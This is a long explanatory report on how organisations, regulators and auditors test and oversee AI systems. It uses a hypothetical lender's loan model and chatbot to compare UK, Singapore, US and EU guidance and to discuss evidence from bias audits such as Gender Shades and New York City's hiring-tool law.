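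The results have to reach somebody who can spend money or stop the service. A one-page quarterly report to the board could list overdue tests, unrepaired faults and their age, blocks that were overruled, and the number of customers affected. The board should answer each serious item in writing. Directors will learn more from reading that 140 people received the wrong reason for a refusal than from an average score of 96%.

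Most of this advice has not been shown to reduce harm. Kim and colleagues cite a review that found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came with no evidence, even suggestive evidence, that they were usable or effective. Descriptions of what organisations do are easier to find. Participants in Kim and colleagues' own study described internal, improvised governance, in which some team leaders set their own standards because no central team did. Such accounts, like the HFS survey described earlier, show that routines are often weak, but they can't show how many faults a better routine would prevent. The lender can collect some evidence of its own by recording how long each fault lasted and who found it, before and after it changes a procedure.

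### Bringing in outsiders

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed a process for outside assessors, which they call assurance and distinguish from an audit. In their usage, an audit mainly examines a system's results after deployment for breaches of rules. Assurance also examines how the organisation built the system. It can begin before a model exists, and the assessors work with the organisation on improvements. Both an auditor and an assurance provider might calculate the lender's impact ratio from last year's decisions, but the assurance provider would also ask who chose the cut-off and whether they consulted the staff who hear appeals. Other researchers use "audit" for both kinds of work, so a buyer should check what a contract covers.

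The process has four steps:

1. The assessor identifies people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and the communities the system affects.
2. The assessor interviews them, using a matrix that shows which of them is responsible for each stage of the system's life, and collects data, code, models and documents.
3. For each stage, the assessor grades the process and its outcome separately as "lagging", "basic", "intermediate" or "industry-leading".
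4. The assessor gives the whole system one of four overall grades and writes a report with recommendations.

One of the overall grades means that the assessor had too little access to judge. This is sensible because it stops an organisation from getting a better result by withholding its records. The description of the next level up also serves as a recommendation, and the assessor can check on a later visit whether the organisation followed it.

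The researchers tried the process on two systems. A private company had already abandoned the first, a tool that labelled business documents. They interviewed four employees and learned that leaders had pushed for the project to show that the company was doing something with AI, despite scant evidence that it was technically feasible. The intended users had little say at the start, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The second system, which was still in testing, helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. One of the seven people they interviewed about it was a user who wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out.

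An accuracy test would have missed these problems, and the researchers reasonably conclude that outside review may be most valuable early, before an organisation has spent much money. But the trials are weak evidence that the process works. The researchers applied it themselves and revised it after starting with the first system. They did not collect either system's data, performance results or documentation, so they tried grading outcomes without the evidence the grades are supposed to be based on. They interviewed nobody from the affected communities and did not compare the process with what happened at organisations that used another method or none.

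They also consulted six experts, who heard a ten-minute presentation of the process. The experts mostly found it sound and easy to learn, but some warned that assessors might reach different judgements and that errors could be severe. One thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI, and several suggested changes for companies that use another company's model. The researchers call their evidence exploratory. Their funding came partly from a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services.

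The UK government has tried to encourage a market for such services. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market and values their contribution to the economy in 2024 at about £1.01 billion. It projects that this contribution will exceed £18.8 billion by 2035, but only if the UK overcomes the barriers to adopting AI. Independent assessors are a relatively small part of this market, which also includes companies that check systems they developed or deployed themselves.

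The Carnegie Mellon study describes several obstacles to the growth of outside assurance. Outsiders often can't get the data and results they need unless a law requires access. Accreditation for AI auditors is at an early stage, and a poorly trained assessor may miss a serious fault. Most of the frameworks the study's experts knew were private or internal, so two assessors may hold the same system to different standards. Demand is also uncertain. One expert couldn't "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance.

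The government that published the roadmap left office in 2026, so the lender shouldn't count on its plans to produce a ready supply of qualified assessors. The lender's board should choose the assessor, agree the fee before the work starts, and receive the report directly, which gives the lender some protection. If the system owner does all three instead, the assessor has a strong reason to please the owner.

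### The Financial Conduct Authority's examples

On 19 October 2026, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in financial firms' use of AI. It drew them from its contacts with industry, its supervision of firms, and schemes such as AI Live Testing, according to its *AI in financial services* (2026). The FCA has long said that it won't introduce rules specific to AI. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), a report by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says that firms welcomed this policy but struggled to work out how existing rules applied to new uses. A parliamentary committee had asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year.

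The examples cover the Consumer Duty, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The Consumer Duty requires firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers, including vulnerable ones, so the hypothetical lender has a reason to test whether the chatbot helps a customer who mentions losing their job. Governance would include naming the person responsible for the chatbot, and resilience would include a drill in which the supplier's model is unavailable.

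*Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the FCA found AI governance lagging behind deployment, with weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. The FCA also saw a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers, according to *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026). Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the regulator has found failings at more than 200 firms, and that lawyers expect it to respond through supervision and enforcement.

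Lawyers disagree about how useful the examples are. Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the good and poor practices and to keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings do little to clarify those expectations. Both views can be right, because an example of unclear accountability can prompt the lender to look for the same weakness in its own organisation. But the example doesn't show how large a gap in approval rates is acceptable or how often to test, so the lender still has to set and defend those limits itself.

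### When the model belongs to a supplier

A firm that uses a supplier's model usually can't see its training data or its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but is still responsible for the decisions it makes with the model. The FCA consulted about 140 firms in 2025, and MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) reports that it was a "challenge" to assess whether a supplier's use of AI fits a firm's own risk framework. Ropes & Gray (2026) adds that the FCA has highlighted investment firms' heavy reliance on outside providers.

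UK regulators can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" and oversee it directly. They had not designated any when Addleshaw Goddard wrote its assessment, although reliance on a few cloud and AI companies was growing. The lender therefore can't assume that a regulator has checked its supplier.

A lender can learn a lot about a model without seeing inside it. Suppose it buys credit scores from a company that also collects repayment records. The lender could send the company 5,000 old applications and compare the scores with what happened to the loans. But the company may have trained its model on those same loans, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. The lender should use loans that finished after the company finalized the version being tested, and send only what it knew when each customer applied.

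The lender should also build a simple scorecard of its own for comparison. If the bought-in score ranks 80% of pairs correctly and the scorecard 78%, the lender may decide that the extra two points aren't worth the loss of control. Even if it keeps the supplier's score, it can use the scorecard as a fallback during an outage. *Buzzacott's AI in asset management*, a consultancy's advice to investment firms, likewise recommends that firms map their reliance on model suppliers and plan for a model's failure.

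Some information can come only from the supplier, so the lender needs it in the contract. Besides permission to test and a ban on training with its test questions, it should ask for these terms:

| Contract term | Why the lender needs it |
|---|---|
| Notice of every material change, with both versions available during the notice period | To compare the old and new versions on the same cases |
| Test reports that name the version, the data and the groups of people tested | To judge how far the supplier's results apply to its own customers |
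| Notice of serious faults within two working days | To find and help affected customers quickly |
| Access to relevant records for the lender's auditor and regulator | To investigate a decision after a complaint |
| The main factors behind each score | To give applicants accurate reasons for a refusal |

The notice period should give the lender enough time to act on the information. Running the chatbot's test suite might take two working days, grading a sample by hand three, investigating differences five, adjusting the prompts and retesting five, and independent review another five. The total is 20 working days, or four weeks. With 30 days' notice, the lender would have almost no time left if its first adjustment failed. A second attempt might take another ten working days, bringing the total to six weeks, so 60 days is a safer request.

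A small customer may not be able to negotiate any of this with a large AI company, but it can reduce what it asks of the model. The lender's chatbot could answer general questions and pass anything about a particular applicant's refusal to staff. The lender could also run a model whose weights anyone can download. No supplier could then change the model without the lender's knowledge, but the lender would have to maintain and secure it. A customer with a weak contract has the most need for its own test suite, because those tests may be its only warning that something has changed.

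### A lender with twelve employees

A small firm can't fill six separate roles. At a lender with twelve employees and 300 applications a month, for example, one director could own the loan system, and an analyst could build the model and run the routine tests. The head of collections, who had no part in building the model, could act as the challenger, with a written right to block a release and to appeal to the other directors. But someone who deals with defaults all day may worry too little about good customers the model refuses, so the employee who handles complaints should also review each release.

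The FCA accepts a lighter approach for small firms in a related area, monitoring customer outcomes under the Consumer Duty. In its July 2026 review, the FCA said that smaller firms could use a focused set of indicators if they could show how they identify and address harm (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The small lender might choose five: missing data, early missed payments, approval rates by group, successful appeals, and the chatbot's accuracy on a fixed set of questions.

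Automatic daily alarms would take little staff time. Half a day of checks each month, two days of tests each quarter and six days a year for unplanned events would total 20 days a year. An outside statistician could spend another five days on a yearly validation, which would cost £4,000 at £800 a day. The lender could instead exchange reviewers with a similar firm that serves a different market, provided both sign a confidentiality agreement and keep commercially sensitive information out of the exchange.

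With so few applications, some statistical tests will be weak. If a fifth of applicants belong to group B, the gap in approval rates has a standard error of about seven percentage points in one month's data and two points in a year's. The small lender should pool data across months for this test and read individual cases in the meantime. At about 14 applications per working day, one employee could read every refusal before the letter goes out.

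## How is testing guidance set for organisations?

The lender set most of its own pass marks and testing intervals because regulators and standards bodies rarely specify them in the documents they write for firms. These documents fall into four kinds, which differ mainly in what happens to an organisation that ignores them.

A voluntary framework is advice that an organisation can adopt, adapt or ignore, like the UK public sector's testing framework. A standard is a specification that a committee of experts agrees on through a formal procedure. It is also voluntary, unless a customer writes it into a contract or a legislature refers to it in a law. Supervisory guidance is a regulator's statement of what it expects from the firms it inspects. Departing from it is usually not an offence, but an inspector may ask for the reason. A law creates duties that a regulator or court can enforce, such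 as New York City's requirement that hiring tools have yearly bias audits.

One principle can pass through several of these documents before anyone runs a test. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* describes how the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, moved from broad principles to draft guidelines and an industry handbook. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* summarises the draft guidelines. The last two rows of this table are invented and show what the hypothetical lender might add if it operated in Singapore.

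| Stage | Who writes it | What it contains on bias |
|---|---|---|
| Principles, 2018 | MAS | Fairness, alongside ethics, accountability and transparency |
| Draft guidelines, November 2025 | MAS | Firms should define "fair" outcomes and have controls to find and reduce harmful bias |
| Handbook, March 2026 | A consortium of 24 firms | Practical steps for putting the guidelines into effect |
| Internal policy | The lender | The validator investigates if the impact ratio over a quarter falls below 0.90 |
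| Test | The lender's analyst | The lender approved 50% of group A and 38% of group B, so the ratio is 0.76 and the validator investigates |

The lender sets the only pass mark in the table. Someone at another firm could read the same principles and guidelines and choose 0.80, or a different measure.

### Singapore's guidelines for financial firms

MAS took eight years to get from principles to final guidelines. After 2018 it started Project MindForge, a joint project with industry that produced a risk framework for generative AI in November 2023. It then reviewed how banks were managing their AI models and published an information paper, *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). The risks in that paper include chatbots that give customers wrong information, leading to complaints and bad press. MAS built on this review in the consultation it opened on 13 November 2025, according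 to its announcement in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025).

The draft covered testing at several points in a system's life. According to Baker McKenzie, MAS expected firms to:

1. rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it;
2. test it in proportion to that rating, and add safeguards for any weakness they find;
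3. have somebody independent review it before deployment, with a further review of technology and cybersecurity;
4. monitor all AI in use, including suppliers' AI, and periodically review the combined risk of all of it;
5. control changes, and retire a system that is no longer needed or has become too risky.

The lender's loan model would rate high on impact and reliance because it decides most applications without staff. Bird & Bird's *Singapore* lists credit decisions among the uses for which MAS would set stricter standards of testing, fairness and explanation. A spell-checker would rate low on all three scales and need little more than an entry in the inventory.

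Banks and other firms could comment until the end of January 2026. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association of about 150 financial firms in Asia, sent a 13-page reply. It supported the general approach but objected to many details, several of which concern testing:

- **Reviewers:** ASIFMA wanted MAS to confirm that "independent parties" could be internal teams separate from those running the AI, and that periodic revalidation might be unnecessary if reviewers could rely on operational performance results.
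- **Metrics:** It asked for examples of what firms should monitor.
- **Suppliers:** MAS had proposed that firms do extra testing where a supplier disclosed too little. ASIFMA asked what would count as too little. It also reported that firms were worried about frequent changes to suppliers' AI without notice.
- **Pilots:** It proposed that firms could deploy AI they had piloted on a small scale before they finished evaluating it.
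- **Reproducibility:** It argued that reproducing a model's results was unrealistic even for traditional machine learning, and that firms should document their methods instead.

Some of these requests are reasonable. An internal validator can be independent, as the lender's is, and the worry about unannounced changes fits Chauvin and colleagues' measurements of suppliers' models. But operational results alone are a poor substitute for revalidation, because defaults can take a year to appear. The point about reproducibility holds for retraining, which can produce a slightly different model each time, but not for individual decisions, because the lender can store the finished model and rerun an old application exactly.

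MAS published practical help before the final text was ready. On 20 March 2026 it released the MindForge toolkit, which 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and other partners had developed, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). The toolkit's main part is a handbook with 17 "considerations", each with practices that a firm can adapt. Case studies from participating firms accompany it, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*. Four days later, a committee of Singapore's banking association published a separate handbook on safeguards for generative AI.

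Firms that have run AI systems know which tests are practical, so it makes sense for them to write the handbook, but they also have an interest in describing what they already do as good practice. The consultation has a similar weakness, since a bank can pay people to write a 13-page reply, while someone wrongly refused a loan probably doesn't know the consultation exists.

### What changed in the final version

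MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. The clearest change is to the timetable, which MAS had proposed as a single 12-month transition period. ASIFMA's members did not object to that if MAS supplied checklists and templates, but asked MAS to consider phasing in the guidelines. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* that firms should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028.

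According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the 2027 phase covers oversight and risk management systems, and the 2028 phase covers life-cycle controls and capabilities. The 2028 phase matters most for testing, because the draft placed testing, independent review and monitoring among the life-cycle controls. Firms therefore have a year to set up their oversight and inventory, and another year before MAS expects the tests.

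This order is sensible because testing depends on a complete inventory. But a lender with 10,000 applications a month will make 240,000 decisions between the final guidelines and the date when life-cycle controls are due, twice as many as under the original proposal. MAS's older rules on technology risk and outsourcing still apply in the meantime, and firms can adopt the new controls early.

MAS kept the guidelines' broad scope, although ASIFMA had complained that the draft might impose full AI governance on harmless internal tools and wanted to exclude most AI that suppliers use in their own operations. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that the final guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, and that managing third-party AI risks is one of their four main expectations. Firms can tailor their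 approach to their own risks, which partly answers the complaint.

ASIFMA asked MAS how to measure and monitor risks that build up along a chain of AI agents, and MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes a more specific proposal that MAS has worked on with financial and technology firms. A checkpoint verifies and records each action an agent proposes before the agent can carry it out. For example, if a lender's agent had a limit of £15,000 and proposed a loan of £18,000, the checkpoint would block it. Firms have tried the framework in payments, wealth management, compliance reviews and client services. These trials give MAS some practical experience to draw on in 2027, though a trial by the firms that designed a safeguard is weaker evidence than an independent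 test.

Hogan Lovells calls the draft and the handbook non-binding but thinks MAS is increasingly likely to look at AI governance in routine inspections. Under MAS's general policy, breaking its guidelines is not an offence, but how well a firm follows them can affect MAS's assessment of the firm's risk. In *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, Linklaters considered the draft less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act but still expected it to create major compliance work.

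### The US drops its yearly review

US bank supervisors have removed their fixed interval for reviewing models. In their previous guidance, SR 11-7, issued in April 2011, they told banks to review each model "at least annually but more frequently if warranted". This review could be much lighter than the yearly validation it is sometimes described as. A reviewer had to decide whether the model was working as intended and whether the existing validation was sufficient, and could simply confirm the earlier work. The supervisors also called it good practice to repeat the full validation at a fixed interval, but didn't specify the interval. In a 2025 bulletin, the OCC, which supervises national banks, confirmed that the guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year.

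On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. Under SR 26-2, there is no longer a minimum interval, and the timing and depth of validation depend on the model's purpose and method, how often it changes, the available data and other practical limits.

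The level of oversight also depends heavily on a model's materiality, which combines its purpose with its exposure (how much business depends on it). A bank may only need to list the models it considers immaterial and watch for signs that they are becoming important. The supervisors describe more rigorous oversight for material models. Banks should generally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need can use it sooner if it tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and considers controls such as restricted use or closer monitoring. The supervisors kept the idea of "effective challenge".

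Three other features reduce the guidance's reach:

- **Enforcement:** The agencies set no enforceable standards and state that they won't criticise a bank for not complying. They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.
- **Size:** The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although smaller banks with unusually large model risks may also find it relevant.
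- **Type of AI:** It leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. The bank's own risk management has to determine suitable controls.

If the lender were a large US bank, its loan model would fall under SR 26-2, but its chatbot and lending agent would not. The lender is probably too small to be part of the guidance's main audience. It approves about 4,900 loans a month, so if they averaged £10,000, it would lend less than £600 million a year.

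The OCC also withdrew the booklet on model risk in its examiners' handbook and a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models. In April, the agencies said they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. That request could lead to more guidance, but it is an early step, comparable to the stage Singapore was at before it published its 2025 draft.

The strongest argument for SR 26-2 is that a uniform testing interval wastes effort. Suppose a bank has 400 models, of which 50 affect large sums of money. A light yearly review of the other 350, at two days each, takes 700 days a year. Spending that time on the 50 important models instead would give each of them another 14 days. A fixed interval can also distract a bank from changes that call for a new review. A bank that reviewed its model in January may see no need to review it again when it changes the data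 source in March. The earlier formula for the best testing interval supports this argument, since it gives longer intervals to models that fail rarely or do little damage.

One argument against removing the yearly minimum is that the bank could miss changes in the 350 models it would now review less. If 2% of them have become important since they were rated, seven important models are getting the attention meant for trivial ones. SR 26-2 expects banks to watch for such changes, but a fixed yearly review required somebody to open the file. A minimum also helps the people who do the testing. When a manager wanted to postpone a review until after a product launch, a validator could cite the supervisor's rule. Now the validator has to persuade the manager on the merits, even though that manager may decide the validation budget.

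Materiality can also miss harm to people outside the bank. In 2011, the supervisors defined model risk as the potential for adverse consequences, but in 2026 they narrowed this to adverse financial consequences. A bank might use a model to decide who gets loans for wheelchair-accessible cars. The portfolio may be too small to matter to the bank's finances, even though the model determines whether several hundred disabled people can buy a car. Fair-lending law still protects those applicants, but it doesn't specify how often the bank must test the model.

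On balance, the supervisors were right to let the depth of testing vary, but they could have kept the yearly minimum, because SR 11-7 already allowed a short review that confirmed earlier work. The exclusion of generative and agentic AI is harder to defend, because banks have the least experience of testing these systems. There is no good evidence yet on whether banks have cut back their testing since April, and large banks with established validation teams may well continue as before. A bank that wants to keep a minimum can write one into its own policy, as the lender has done with its yearly validation.

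### Frameworks and standards that anyone can use

The best-known voluntary framework is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress told the agency to develop. NIST published a concept paper and two drafts, held workshops, and received comments from more than 240 organisations before it issued the first version in January 2023. The framework groups 72 desired outcomes under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Most of the testing is under Measure, where the outcomes include regular evaluation of safety risks, documented evaluation of fairness, and regular assessments that involve independent assessors or internal experts who did not develop the system.

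NIST deliberately does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should accept. Each organisation decides how often to review a system and which result would stop a release. The lender could use the 72 outcomes to find gaps in its programme, such as a system that nobody has tested for bias. However, two lenders could both follow the framework and set very different limits.

Formal standards take longer to develop. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee on AI, to which national standards bodies send experts who prepare drafts and respond to comments. A full international standard normally needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. NIST is trying to speed up this process with "zero drafts", such as the one on AI testing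 that separates verification from validation. It gathers ideas from the public and writes an early text that a standards committee can use as a starting point.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. The organisation must monitor and measure its performance, run internal audits at planned intervals and have its leaders review the results. It can then hire a certification body to check that it meets these requirements. Certificates usually last three years, with a shorter visit each year.

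An auditor who certifies the lender would check that it has a procedure for validating models and that staff follow it. The certificate would not show that the model ranks 80% of pairs correctly or treats group B fairly, because a lender could follow an excellent procedure and still have a mediocre model. Buyers should also ask a certified supplier for its test results.

ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, published in 2025, applies established software-testing methods to AI systems. It is a technical specification, which committees can publish while a subject is still developing. Testing standards like this one help testers choose methods and use the same terms, but they don't set a single acceptable error rate that covers loan models, chatbots and factory sensors.

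Australia's technical standard for AI is more specific about tasks. The Digital Transformation Agency wrote it for Australian Government agencies and divided its criteria into things an agency "must" do and things it "should" do. For example, agencies "must" run load tests and fault injection, and "should" trace test cases back to requirements. Unlike NIST's framework, this sets a clear order of priority, so an agency with a small team or little money can do every "must" first.

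An agency can meet even a mandatory testing requirement with a weak test. If it must run a load test, for example, it might try twice its usual number of users or only 10% more, and only the first test would reveal much about an unusually busy day. The agency could record the highest load it expects and explain why, so that a reviewer can at least question the choice.

### Testing under the EU AI Act

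The European Union's AI Act requires testing of systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so the lender's loan model would be high-risk if it were used for loans to people in the EU. Because the lender built the model for its own use, it would have the duties of both a provider, who develops a system, and a deployer, who uses it.

Before release, the provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance and suited to its purpose. The system must also reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For credit scoring, the provider carries out the formal assessment itself. An independent body must assess some other systems, such as certain products that already need outside certification. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, much like the lender's rule of retesting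 after a planned change.

After releasing an AI system, the provider must carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life and checking that it still meets the Act's requirements. Providers must generally report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days, and sooner in the most severe cases. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. The Act sets no general interval for retesting.

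Companies were originally due to meet the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026. EU legislators amended the Act in 2026 and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

The main reason was that European standards committees had missed their original deadline, so companies would have had legal duties without the standards meant to explain them. The Act relies on these committees to turn phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into technical requirements. A provider that follows an approved standard can presume that it meets the corresponding part of the law. The European Commission first proposed tying the start date to the availability of standards, with final deadlines in case they were late. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, which are easier to plan for but could fall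 before the standards are ready.

The EU approach has an advantage over simply requiring fairness or robustness, because the provider has to choose thresholds before testing. An authority can then ask the lender when and why it chose its limit for missing incomes. But the provider chooses the thresholds, so the authority has to be able to recognise weak ones.

### Outside audits for frontier developers

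The lender's chatbot depends on a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. In the US, a state law and a voluntary agreement now provide for outside auditors at these companies.

Illinois signed SB 315 into law in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and the audit requirement in 2028, which gives developers time to prepare their records and auditors time to learn the work. A legal requirement should help auditors get access to developers, but more auditors will still need to be trained.

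The federal agreement moves faster but is voluntary. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline implements commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so an auditor who starts in early January will have to begin without them or wait.

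A voluntary commitment can start within months, and six large companies could quickly show what a useful audit looks like. But a company that dislikes an auditor's findings has fewer legal reasons to keep the commitment. The Illinois law is slower and covers one state's requirements, but developers can't opt out when it becomes inconvenient.

The lender should not expect either arrangement to replace its own tests. An audit might show that a developer controls who can change a model and investigates dangerous behaviour. It is unlikely to cover whether the lender's chatbot gives customers the right deadline for a review, because that depends on the lender's instructions and rules. The lender can still ask its supplier for the parts of an audit report that cover model changes and serious incidents.

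### The terms side by side

The table compares the main terms. Singapore's testing details come from the 2025 draft, and the EU row covers only high-risk systems.

| | Who is bound | What people test or audit | How often | By whom | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Nobody, unless a contract or law refers to it | AI systems, for safety, reliability, bias and other qualities | Regularly, at intervals the organisation sets | Internal experts who did not build the system, or outside assessors | Nothing required |
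| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that choose certification or agree to it in a contract | Procedures for managing AI | Internal audits at planned intervals; usually a yearly visit by the certifier | Internal auditors and a certification body | Usually the certificate |
| Australian technical standard | Australian Government agencies | AI systems, from design to retirement | Before launch, after changes and during use | The agency's testers | A general statement on the agency's use of AI, under a separate policy |
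| Singapore's guidelines | All financial institutions, as a supervisory expectation | Every use of AI, in proportion to its risk | Before launch, then continuous monitoring and periodic review | The firm, with an independent review before launch | Nothing by default; MAS can inspect |
| SR 26-2 | Nobody strictly; mainly for US banks with over $30 billion in assets | Statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic | Depends on the model and its materiality | Objective experts inside or outside the bank | Nothing by default; supervisors can inspect |
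| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and measures against risk | Before release, after substantial changes, and monitoring throughout use | Mostly the provider; an outside body in some cases | An entry in a public database for most listed uses |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | The developer | Yearly from 2028 | Independent auditors | A safety framework |
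| White House commitment | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal controls | Not specified | Outside auditors | Not specified |

A declined loan applicant in Singapore, the US or the EU would not normally be able to look up how often the lender's model wrongly refuses people. The lender could publish a yearly summary of its approval and error rates by group without waiting for a regulator to require it.

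### Why guidance often has no pass mark

Regulators set numerical requirements mostly for what organisations do rather than for how well their models perform. They can require organisations to run a yearly audit, report incidents within 15 days or keep logs for six months, because those requirements make sense for many kinds of system. A single limit on accuracy or bias for all of them is much harder to justify.

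One reason is that some prediction tasks are harder than others. Suppose a regulator required every credit model to rank at least 75% of pairs correctly. A lender whose customers all have long credit histories might reach 80% with a carelessly built model. A lender that serves people with no credit history might reach only 70% with the best possible model. The rule would approve the first lender and close the second, whose customers might lose their only source of credit.

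To set a pass mark for bias, a regulator would also have to choose between measures that conflict when repayment rates differ between groups. That choice is a political decision about which mistakes matter most, and for whom. Committees often find it easier to agree that AI should be fair, and they can publish guidance in those vaguer terms.

Under the four-fifths rule, anybody can calculate the impact ratio, and because the threshold is fixed, a firm can't quietly change it after a bad result. But the ratio can mislead, as the lender's figures showed earlier, and once firms know the threshold, some will aim for 0.81 and stop looking for the cause of the gap.

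Industry often wants both flexibility and certainty. ASIFMA asked MAS to clarify when a firm is "materially dependent" on AI, but cautioned against definitions or thresholds that might stop firms from judging this for themselves. It also warned that prescriptive rules "may quickly become obsolete". That is a fair point about rules tied to a particular technology, but a less convincing reason to avoid all numerical thresholds, because a regulator can revise them, and a firm that has to justify its own threshold still has plenty of freedom.

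Guidance without pass marks has drawbacks too. Small firms may have to pay consultants to work out what "robust" means for them. Inspectors can't easily compare two firms that use different measures. A firm can meet vague guidance by choosing an easy test. An applicant who suspects unfair treatment has no official limit to cite.

A reasonable compromise is for regulators to fix the procedure and let firms propose the numbers. Each firm would choose its measures and pass marks before testing, explain them, report results with a margin of error, and tell the regulator when it changes a pass mark. EU rules already require thresholds to be chosen in advance. For example, a regulator with reports from 50 lenders might see that most investigate when an impact ratio falls below 0.85 but three wait until 0.70, and could ask those three why. After a few years, the regulator would also have much better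 evidence for setting a common minimum.

The lender can prepare for that now. For each word such as "fair", "robust" or "regularly" in a guideline, the lender should write down the measure it uses, the limit, who chose it and why. For "regularly", the entry might be "every quarter, because a fault would then last about six weeks on average". An inspector who disagrees with six weeks can then propose a different figure instead of debating what "regularly" means.

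## What has periodic testing achieved in practice?

The clearest before-and-after evidence concerns software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of three such products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). They compared error rates by sex and skin colour on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women.

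*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three products from the first audit on the same photographs in August 2018. It also tested two products not included in that audit, from Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error on all faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
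| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three audited companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and the gaps between groups narrowed. The two companies that were not in the first audit still had error rates similar to the other three's initial rates.

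Face analysis seems unlikely to have improved across the whole industry by as much as it did at the audited companies. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos the first time, so their trend is unknown. But if Amazon's error rate had fallen by even 17.7 points, the smallest fall among the audited companies, it would have started at 49%, which is hardly better than chance.

The researchers also did not pick the audited companies at random, and those companies may already have been working on new versions. The comparison can't separate the effect of being tested from the effect of bad publicity, so it is weak evidence that testing works when the results stay inside a company. A lower error rate on a set of photographs also doesn't measure how much harm was avoided.

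The audited companies also knew what kind of photograph they would be judged on. A common objection to audits is that people work to raise their scores once the scores have consequences. This isn't always bad, since a company that adds many varied photographs of darker-skinned women to its training data should improve both on the test and in use. But tuning a product to official portraits of politicians may improve only its test results. Testers can tell the difference by adding new photographs taken in other light and from other angles.

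A third round of testing on the same products would be difficult because IBM stopped selling general-purpose face-analysis software in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the feature that guesses a person's sex. In *Actionable Auditing Revisited*, Raji and Buolamwini (2023) still described the real-world impact of such audits as hard to understand.

### New York City's yearly bias audits

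Gender Shades depended on researchers who chose to do the work, whereas New York City tried to make testing routine by law. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to have an independent auditor test the tools every year and to publish a summary of the results. Employers must also tell applicants that they use such a tool.

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share selected in each group, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor then calculates impact ratios from these rates. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

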